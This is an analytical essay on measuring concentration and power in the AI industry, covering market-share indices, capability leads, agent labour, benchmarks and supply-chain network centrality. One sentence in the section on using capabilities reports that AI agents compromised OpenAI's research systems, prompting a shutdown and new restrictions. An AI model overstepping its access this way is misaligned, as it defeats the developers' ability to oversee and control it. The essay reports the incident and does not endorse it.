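| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Tokens on Vercel, July 2026 | Vercel | 1,790 | 5.6 |
| Consumer usage, 2026 | Fideres | 2,760 | 3.6 |
| Revenue of AI startups | The Information | 3,960 | 2.5 |
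| Spending on Vercel, July 2026 | Vercel | 4,238 | 2.4 |

The measures based on money and consumer use are all far above the American threshold. The model market is unconcentrated only when measured by releases, downloads or OpenRouter's tokens. A release counts the same whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million, so the lowest score in the table mainly shows that many organisations can build such a model.

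Thomas concludes that when nobody can calculate shares for the whole market, the usual steps of defining a market, measuring shares and judging power merge into a single inquiry into how competition works. He also calls for more research, especially surveys. Some of the best-known surveys come from investors. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and published *2026* (2026), had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 40% to 27% in an earlier survey. The two surveys have different leaders, but either set of shares gives an index above 2,300, which indicates a highly concentrated market.

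### Does concentration mean power?

Many economists would object to treating concentration as a measure of market power. As Akimitsu recounts, Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that it is not a reliable one. A national or industry-wide figure may not match any market in which customers choose, and a firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned in the same year against inferring market power directly from concentration, a practice economists had already discredited. The choice of market boundary can even reverse a trend. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

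Akimitsu replies that a concentration score is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard. A chip maker that needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography cannot use anything else, so the score for ASML's market reflects a real bottleneck. This is a good answer to the complaint about boundaries, but it doesn't address Shapiro's point about efficiency, since ASML may have the whole market because nobody else has managed to build the machine. That point matters more to a court deciding whether a company has broken the law than to someone measuring power, because a supplier that earned its monopoly fairly can still refuse to sell.

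Akimitsu accepts that a high share may give little control over prices if new firms can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful too. For minerals such as gallium, which make up a tiny part of a chip's cost, he thinks the danger is losing the supply altogether.

His own standard counts against his low score for models. The score treats all models as one market, but Vercel writes that "DeepSeek and Opus were never competing" (Opus is one of Anthropic's most capable models). Buyers on its service first decide how capable a model the task needs, then compare prices among models at that level. Anthropic collected more than 80% of spending on coding agents, which would give that market an index above 6,400, between those for memory and packaging. The market can also be defined more broadly. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI products often compete with products that don't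 use AI, and counting those would lower every AI developer's share.

Switching models on Vercel takes one line of code. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70% by moving to open models that scored better than the closed ones they were using. Open models usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Many customers stay anyway, perhaps because benchmarks miss something they value, or out of habit and caution. If they stay for quality, Anthropic's share could disappear when a better model arrives. The suspension of Fable 5 is a weak test of customer loyalty, because the model had been public for only days before the shutdown and few teams had had time to come to rely on it. Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before.

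### A dashboard in place of one score

Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of six indicators: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weight given to each would vary between technologies and over time. Aoki, who works at Japan's competition authority, is concerned with whether newcomers can challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can shut them out, which market shares at a single point in time don't show.

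Vercel's data illustrate some of these indicators. Mobility, measured by share of tokens, is extremely high. Google fell from nearly 40% of tokens in April to 10.7% in July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1% to a quarter. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models jumped from 36% of tokens to 56% in August. Entry looks easy too. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and by the end of the month it ranked eighth. Customers also switch often. Among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

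Shares of spending changed much less. The four largest frontier developers held at least 93% of spending for seven months, then fell to 89% in July. The ranking by spending can still change. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on 30 November. Access to inputs is the worst of the indicators, because every developer depends on the same few makers of memory, packaging and lithography machines.

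A regulator with this dashboard would see a contestable market for cheap models, a slower-moving market for expensive ones, and severe bottlenecks in the hardware behind both. The HHI for model usage does not show any of this. But the dashboard has no fixed weights, so two authorities with the same data could disagree about whether to act.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. All four risk excessive concentration, but in different layers, which is a reason to track each layer separately. Chip and compute providers do well in every one. If models become cheap and interchangeable, developers' shares could even out while power moves to their suppliers. The HHI is also calculated as if competitors were independent, so it would not reflect ties between them. Anthropic, for example, rents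 chips from Google and SpaceX, both of which sell rival models. Applying the same formula to one company's suppliers, instead of a market's sellers, would show some of this reliance.

### Power that is never sold

Market shares record only what outsiders buy, download or use. Google's and Meta's recommendation systems may give the companies considerable influence over what people know, but these systems add nothing to either company's share of the market for models.

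A model that a developer keeps for itself also has no market share. Goujon and colleagues note that frontier developers are already starting to use their own models to speed up work on the next ones. A developer with limited chips has to divide them between its customers and its own research. If it shifted chips to research because its best model had become more valuable there, it would have less to sell, and its market share would fall while its lead over other developers grew.

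## Shares of strategic capabilities

The aim of measuring capabilities directly is to find out what an actor can do with AI and how many others can do the same. This measurement would include the advantage a company gets from a model it never sells.

A capability is strategic if it can change who wins a struggle over money, security or political control. Examples include breaking into computer networks, automating AI research, planning military operations and persuading people on a large scale. Even a strong capability gives a company no advantage if almost any other company has it too, as with using AI to translate contracts.

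A company's share of the world's chips is its own chips divided by the total, but capabilities have no such total. If two developers have equally good hacking models, each can do everything the other can, so neither has a half share. Test scores can't be used to calculate shares either, because their scales usually have no meaningful zero. On such a scale, a model that scores 160 is not 7% more capable than one that scores 150. Researchers therefore measure how long a lead lasts, who can use the capability, or how much work it supplies.

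### Leads in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score for each model. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses that rate to convert gaps in points into months, based on the best scores in the index in late May 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind OpenAI |
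|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The error ranges of the top four overlap, so OpenAI's lead in May was likely but not certain. Developers have released stronger models since then.

Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models in 2026 at four months, or 8 points, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months. The mismatch is probably because "lag" can mean two things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between the day a closed model first reached a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. By that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because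 it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. The time lag measures how soon others get capabilities the leader used to have, but the distance to the leader's current model matters more in a direct contest.

The lag also varies with the task. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

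| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Single cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

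It is unclear even whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It grew slightly on the general index, but AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025.

AISI's 70 single tasks each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. Its main network test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up better on the single tasks than on the network test. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning.

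GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, because such a lag means only that GLM-5.2 matches closed models from before those jumps.

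AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers can download something similar. A lead measured in months is less suitable for comparing periods, because it shrinks when progress speeds up. An 8-point gap equals almost seven months at 14 points a year but under three and a half at 28, so rivals would seem to be catching up even though the gap in points had not changed.

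### Leads that close and leads that last

Whether a developer on a small, fixed budget ever catches a leader whose spending keeps growing depends on how one scores performance, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They call a metric "meek" if the gap eventually shrinks to nothing and "mighty" if it doesn't.

In their model, better chips and better algorithms help both developers equally, and only the leader also spends more every year. Both start with the same effective compute, C₀, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. After *t* years the laggard has *a*ᵗC₀ and the leader has *b*ᵗC₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. A performance metric P is meek if

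P(*b*ᵗC₀) − P(*a*ᵗC₀) → 0 as *t* grows.

Every metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up just below the ceiling. Under some mild conditions on its shape, a metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Hardly any metric grows that slowly. Raising compute a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, increases log log C by about 3%.

The paper illustrates this with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. They estimate that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, algorithms by 2.8 and the leader's spending by 3, which makes *a* about 3.8 and *b* about 11.4. The laggard then follows the leader's path at 55% of its speed. If both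 start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023, these assumptions give:

| | Leader after 4 years | Laggard after 4 years | Leader after 8 years | Laggard after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 1,325 hours | 18 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 89% | 56% | 99.8% | 92% |

For the same two developers, the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls from 33 percentage points to 7, while the gap in time horizon grows from about 10 hours to about 1,300. As the paper notes, these numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

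The laggard's delay lengthens on either metric. After eight years it is where the leader was after 4.4 years, so it is 3.6 years behind, even though its score on one-hour tasks has nearly caught up. The formula would put a fixed-budget developer about 17 months behind by May 2026, but Epoch AI found that actual open-weight developers were four months behind at that point. Presumably companies such as Moonshot have raised their spending too, or have learned from the leaders' models.

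The right metric depends on what people want from the capability. Some dangerous uses need only a minimum level of skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. An attacker who wants that result does not need the best model. But the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack have no obvious limit.

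In contests, the value of a better system depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a good chess program no longer has an advantage over a mediocre one against human players. When two programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Military planning resembles a match between programs, and so does persuasion when rival campaigns court the same voters. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such "positional" rewards from their framework, but note that the leader may win the whole prize every time, however small its advantage.

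The argument that laggards will catch up depends on their sharing in technical progress. If leaders keep their best algorithms secret, catching up takes longer, but it still happens eventually as long as some progress spreads. The theorems also concern the very long run. A gap widens before it closes, and a leader could use those years to make its position permanent. Fogelson and colleagues expect some capabilities to spread and others to stay with whoever can afford the most compute.

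### Exclusive access

A lag in months usually starts from public release dates, which hide the time a developer has a model to itself. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, gives it to a few partner companies in March, sells it to everyone in May and sees a rival match it in September. Outsiders would count a lead of four months. The laboratory's real lead over its rival was eight, and for the first two months nobody else could use the model at all. (These dates are invented.)

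Measuring exclusive access requires recording when the developer's staff, selected partners, paying customers and the public each first got access to each capability. Scores are often missing for systems that only the developer's staff can use. For example, the Epoch AI index lists AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind had announced but not released, without a score.

An outside assessor can fill the gap if the developer gives it access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. The team saw performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively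 guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's models already give it faster AI research, a strategic capability that a rival without equally good models would find hard to match.

Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore seems to believe it knows something its rivals don't, which is itself weak evidence of a lead.

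METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how late such information can reach the public. METR read a private version of the risk report and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this opinion on 5 November, nearly four months later.

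Access records are easy to interpret because a group either can use a model or can't. But they give the same weight to a trivial capability as to a decisive one, so they are useful only alongside an estimate of what the capability can do.

### Copies, speed and success

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so one way to express its capability is as a quantity of labour:

labour supplied = copies × speed relative to a person × success rate

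In a hypothetical example, developer A can run 100,000 copies of its model, and developer B can run 200,000 copies of a weaker one. Both models work five times as fast as a person. A's model succeeds at 40% of tasks and B's at 10%.

A: 100,000 × 5 × 0.4 = 200,000 workers

B: 200,000 × 5 × 0.1 = 100,000 workers

Developer A supplies two-thirds of the labour with one-third of the copies. Labour, unlike test scores, can be added up across developers, so we can calculate each developer's share of the total.

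The formula assumes that telling successes from failures takes no work. Suppose instead that people must check every result and that each developer has enough staff to check 10,000 a day. A then gets 4,000 good results a day and B gets 1,000, so A's share rises to 80%. But if each task is a day's work for a person, A's output is only 2% of what the first calculation gave. When checking limits output, a developer can increase it a great deal by improving its success rate but hardly at all by running more copies.

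Price affects how many copies of a model a given budget can run. AISI found that one long run of its network test cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $85,000 would pay for 1,000 runs of Opus, about 1,850 of GLM-5.2 or about 71,000 of DeepSeek's model. Under the formula, DeepSeek's model could make up for a very low success rate with more runs. But if no copy can get past a certain step of the attack, more runs won't help. The formula works for jobs that consist of many separate tasks, but it overstates the labour available for jobs that need a minimum level of skill.

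Chips also limit the number of copies. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Uneven results inside OpenAI

Real success rates vary too much for any single number to fit the formula. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

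If the results were independent, agents would complete both tasks without help in about 20% of projects that required one task of each of these last two kinds (0.79 × 0.25). People therefore remain necessary even where agents do one part of the work very well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewed researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. The researchers said that the ideas they discussed from work on the model GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

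OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the models. An earlier set of OpenAI's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI.

Counting the agents' hours makes their contribution look much larger. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An earlier figure was 3.1, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the science. OpenAI's survey of 101 people offers a rough check. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. To that respondent, six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without,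 which implies that agents raise output per person by at least two-thirds. The survey answers are only opinions, but they concern usefulness, which runtime doesn't measure.

Usage, like success, was uneven. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision, and the estimate partly relies on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks. Until developers agree on how to define automated research, nobody can calculate one laboratory's share of the world's total.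 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that laboratories are best placed to track this automation but may not want to share the results, because of competition and fear of regulation.

### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks lose their value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process with a simple model:

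observed score = true quality + bias + noise / B

B is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how many of its questions still separate the leading models. A question separates them best when it is near the limit of what they can do. It no longer separates them once every model gets it right or developers have trained on it. If B halves, the noise doubles and its variance quadruples.

Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models all score near 100%. The leader is then likely to look closer to its rivals than it is. Harder questions would reveal the gap, but Esposito and Zhang argue that only a few experts can write them and that the cost rises steeply as models improve.

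Developers can also choose which results to publicise. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. If Moonshot had published only those 12 results, K3 would have seemed better than Fable 5 at everything.

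Subtler tuning to benchmarks may affect whole indices. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one possible explanation METR gives is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Another is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

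A capability gives an actor power only if the actor can use it, which takes compute, permission and people who act on the results. OpenAI had less permission in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted its advanced models further after tests of Astra. OpenAI said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that its people still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. These restrictions limit what OpenAI can do with a model but would not lower the model's benchmark scores.

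## Position in the supply network

A company's power can come from its position among other companies rather than its size. ASML sells its most advanced lithography machines to only a few chip makers, but nobody can make the best AI chips without those machines. Researchers try to measure this kind of power with network analysis, which maps who deals with whom and scores each firm's position.

### How deals become a graph

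*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents the supply chain as a graph, in which each point is an organisation and each line, or tie, is a dealing between two of them. If one side provides something, such as chips, a model or capital, the tie is an arrow from provider to receiver. A partnership counts as a tie in both directions.

The Colossus lease is the last arrow in this chain:

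TSMC → Nvidia → SpaceX → Anthropic

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, SpaceX's AI arm filled a data centre with them, and Anthropic rents them. Analysts have several ways to score a company's position in such a chain, and different methods rank different companies first.

*Degree* is the number of ties a firm has, counting arrows both in and out. The textbook chapter *Centrality and power* explains why ties can bring power, using a star-shaped network in which one actor deals with six others. If one of the six refuses to trade, the actor in the middle can go to the other five, but any of the six who stops trading with the middle actor has nobody left to trade with.

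*Betweenness* measures how often a firm lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of i = Σ g(s,t,i) / g(s,t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other firms, s and t, where g(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t and g(s,t,i) is the number of those that pass through i. A firm with high betweenness may be able to delay, inspect or charge for whatever moves between the others.

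*PageRank*, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a firm a high score if high-scoring firms point to it:

PageRank of i = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ (PageRank of j) / (arrows leaving j)

The sum runs over every firm j with an arrow to i, n is the number of firms, and d is usually 0.85. The score is meant to measure the standing a firm gains from being connected to important firms.

*SpringRank* places firms on a ladder, with suppliers above their customers. It chooses the scores s that make this total as small as possible:

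Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)², over all arrows from i to j

Each arrow pulls the supplier's score toward exactly one point above the customer's. If two firms supply each other equally, the pulls cancel out and the firms get the same score. A high score is meant to identify a firm whose inputs everyone further down relies on.

For the four-company chain, the scores are:

| Score | TSMC | Nvidia | SpaceX | Anthropic |
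|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| SpringRank | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In a supply network with arrows running from supplier to customer, PageRank ranks Anthropic first and TSMC last because it favors companies where supplies end up. SpringRank favors companies where supplies start, so it ranks TSMC first and Anthropic last.

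### The AI industry on one map

Cen and colleagues started from 36 providers of AI models. For each one, they searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They found over 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and listed every pair of actors with a relationship, along with the relationship's type, direction and status. The result covers about 9,700 actors.

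Most of the analysis leaves out individual people, purely competitive relations, deals that had ended and actors that appeared fewer than three times, leaving 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. The table shows the six actors with the most ties, counting established supply, investment, ownership, partnership and similar relationships.

| Actor | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Actors reached within two steps |
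|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.0144 | 1,660 |

Google has the highest degree and betweenness. Its betweenness score of 0.163 means, on the usual scale, that about 16% of the shortest routes between other actors pass through it.

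OpenAI has the highest PageRank, but that may not be a sign of power. Cen and colleagues do not specify the direction in which they ran PageRank, though the results look as if it followed the arrows from supplier to customer. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, has only about a third of Anthropic's PageRank, and Nvidia has a third of OpenAI's when only supply ties are counted. If this reading is right, OpenAI ranks first because important firms supply and fund it, which suggests dependence at least as much as influence.

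Nvidia reaches the most actors within two steps, meaning its direct customers and partners plus theirs. But when only supply ties are counted, Google reaches 1,019 actors, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017. The count can also make a small supplier with one well-connected customer look as influential as a much larger one, because a single tie to a hub adds all of the hub's customers. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, has 78 supply ties and reaches 877 actors, while OpenAI has 311 and reaches 852.

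SpringRank produces a very different ranking. Among actors with at least 50 supply ties, TSMC ranks first (1.60), followed by the chip company Groq (1.41) and then Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which all rent out computing capacity. The United States (−0.79), India and American federal agencies rank at the bottom because they mostly buy. If only ties that involve models are counted, Together AI and Amazon rank highest.

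TSMC's first place fits what other evidence shows about the chip industry. The next few places are harder to believe. Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, but they rank above Nvidia, probably because the documents also mention many things Nvidia receives from others. ASML is missing from the top six, perhaps because it has fewer than 50 recorded ties. SpringRank shows which firms are upstream, but many upstream firms are easy to replace.

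### Concentration and clusters

Cen and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the ties are spread across companies. It is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 when one company has nearly all of them. The last column of the table converts the HHI into the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same HHI.

| Ties counted | Companies | Gini | Held by the top tenth | Equal companies |
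|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |

Hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, as it was in Akimitsu's market shares, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because each tie in the network counts for both of the firms it connects. Even a monopolist that supplied every other firm would hold only half of the total, and its customers the rest, so this HHI can never get near the monopoly score of a market. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would show higher concentration.

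The number of actors has grown steadily, most sharply in late 2024 and early 2025. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share of ties fell during 2023 and have tended to rise since. The number of equal companies has also tended to rise. Cen and colleagues treat all three trends as signs of growing concentration, but by their own definition, a higher number of equal companies means less concentration.

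The three trends can occur together. In an invented example, a network starts with 20 firms. The top two each hold 20% of the ties, and the rest share the remaining 60% equally. The top tenth therefore holds 40%, and the network is as concentrated as one with 10 equal firms. Later the network has 200 firms. The top 20 each hold 4% of the ties, and the rest share the remaining 20% equally. The top tenth now holds 80%, but the network is only as concentrated as one with 31 equal firms. The leading group is further ahead of a growing number of small firms, but no single leader dominates as much as before. Something similar may have happened in AI since 2023, and that would be different from one company taking over.

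Cen and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to find groups of actors with many more ties among themselves than chance would produce. One group of 463 actors includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another, with 430 members, includes Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and American federal agencies. Google is in a third group with Apple and Perplexity, and Nvidia is in a fourth with Intel, Cisco and Dell. Members of a group aren't necessarily allies. The United States is in the same group as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, presumably because so many documents discuss its restrictions on Chinese companies.

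The groups overlap a lot, with 55% of ties crossing from one to another. Google has 574 neighbours outside its own group, and OpenAI has 496. Among hardware ties alone, Nvidia has 165 such neighbours, and AMD is second with only 48. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to the failure of these bridging firms. That is plausible for Nvidia, given its share of the chip market. But TSMC has only 27 neighbours outside its group, even though Nvidia could not easily replace it. Counting bridges identifies firms that many others deal with, so it can miss a chokepoint that has only a few customers.

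### What the ties leave out

A tie in this dataset is any reported relationship, regardless of size, so the Colossus lease counts the same as a software trial. In February 2026, 31 documents described Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI. Some gave a figure of up to $100 billion and others about $20 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the graph.

Cen and colleagues count each kind of tie between two companies once for every month in which it is reported, so the total depends more on repeated reporting than on how much money is involved. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in all 48 months, a partnership tie in 47 and a supply tie in 39, or at least 134 ties in total. The 48 investment ties reflect journalists repeatedly mentioning that Microsoft had invested, not 48 separate investments. This repetition particularly affects the concentration figures, which use the monthly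 counts.

The starting list of 36 names that the researchers searched for has an even larger effect. All 15 of the actors with the most ties were on it. The search allowed up to 60 results per name per month, and Google had two names on the list, DeepMind and Google AI, which the researchers later merged. The extra searches may partly explain why Google ranks first. TSMC, AMD and Oracle had no searches of their own and appear only when a document about another company mentions them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is best near the large model providers, and they hope to extend the list.

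Most of the ties also rest on thin evidence, since about 80% appear in only one document. The language model's reading seems reliable, though. When the researchers checked 50 random records by hand, 45 were correct in every field they examined, four had sources they could no longer check, and one gave the wrong status. This check can detect invented ties but can't show which ties are missing. The searches were in English, from San Francisco, and could not get past many paywalls. The data also leave out confidential contracts and the terms of many public ones, such as the exit clauses that determine how much a supplier can threaten.

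The dataset is therefore good for tracing particular relationships, each of which links to its source. Its rankings are weaker evidence, and small differences between the leaders probably mean nothing.

### Why the firm in the middle may bargain badly

Better data would not remove a deeper problem, which is that a central position can be a weak one. Imagine five traders in a line:

A – B – C – B – A

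Suppose five traders are arranged in a line, A-B-C-B-A, and each can make only one deal, with a neighbour. The B's have the most power, even though C lies between the most pairs of other traders (four, compared with three for each B and none for the A's). Every possible deal involves a B, and there are only two B's for the three other traders, so at least one of those three always ends up with nothing. C is in a weak position because each of its two possible partners can deal instead with an A, who has no other option and will accept a poor price.

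*Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports a 1983 laboratory test of this by Cook, Emerson and colleagues, in which people bargained over points. Linked pairs could divide 24 points, and each person could complete only one deal per round. Some pairs had a less valuable option of dividing 8 points. People in the B position took an average of 13.97 points in deals with C and 15.43 in deals with A, compared with 12 for an even split. Traders in the B position also earned more than the most central trader in every simulation of the same network and of three larger ones, with up to 13 traders.

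Bonacich responded with a family of measures that can treat well-connected partners as either a help or a hindrance. The score of trader i depends on the scores of its partners:

cᵢ = Σ (α + β × cⱼ), over all partners j

In matrix form, c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1, where R is a table with a 1 for each pair of partners and a 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix and the final 1 is a column of ones. The constant α only sets the scale. If the weight β is positive, strong partners make a trader stronger. If it is negative, they make the trader weaker, because they have other options. If it is zero, the score is proportional to the number of ties.

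With α = 1 and β = −0.4, the line of traders gives three equations:

A = 1 − 0.4B
B = 2 − 0.4(A + C)
C = 2 − 0.8B

The solution is A = 0.38, B = 1.54 and C = 0.77. This fully matches the experiment, in which B did better against A than against C, implying that C was stronger than A. Cook and colleagues had expected A and C to be equally weak.

The ranking depends heavily on β:

| Weight β | A | B | C |
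|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| −0.55 | −1.08 | 3.78 | −2.16 |

C ranks first when the weight β is positive, as it does under betweenness, and last, behind the traders at the ends, when β is strongly negative. The software manual at RDocumentation warns that the scores are unstable when β changes, especially when it is negative, and advises users to have a theoretical reason for the value they choose. The measure did not work in the seven-person network, where it gave the same scores for every value of β. Bonacich got the right order there only after an adjustment he called ad hoc.

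### Which score suits which supply

A well-connected partner can help or hurt, depending on whether one deal rules out another. Anthropic can sell access to Claude through Amazon's cloud and Google's at the same time, and each cloud company's customers add to Anthropic's reach. Bonacich's measure would use a positive weight here, and PageRank or the number of actors within two steps would also make some sense. The same applies to information, since passing it on does not use it up.

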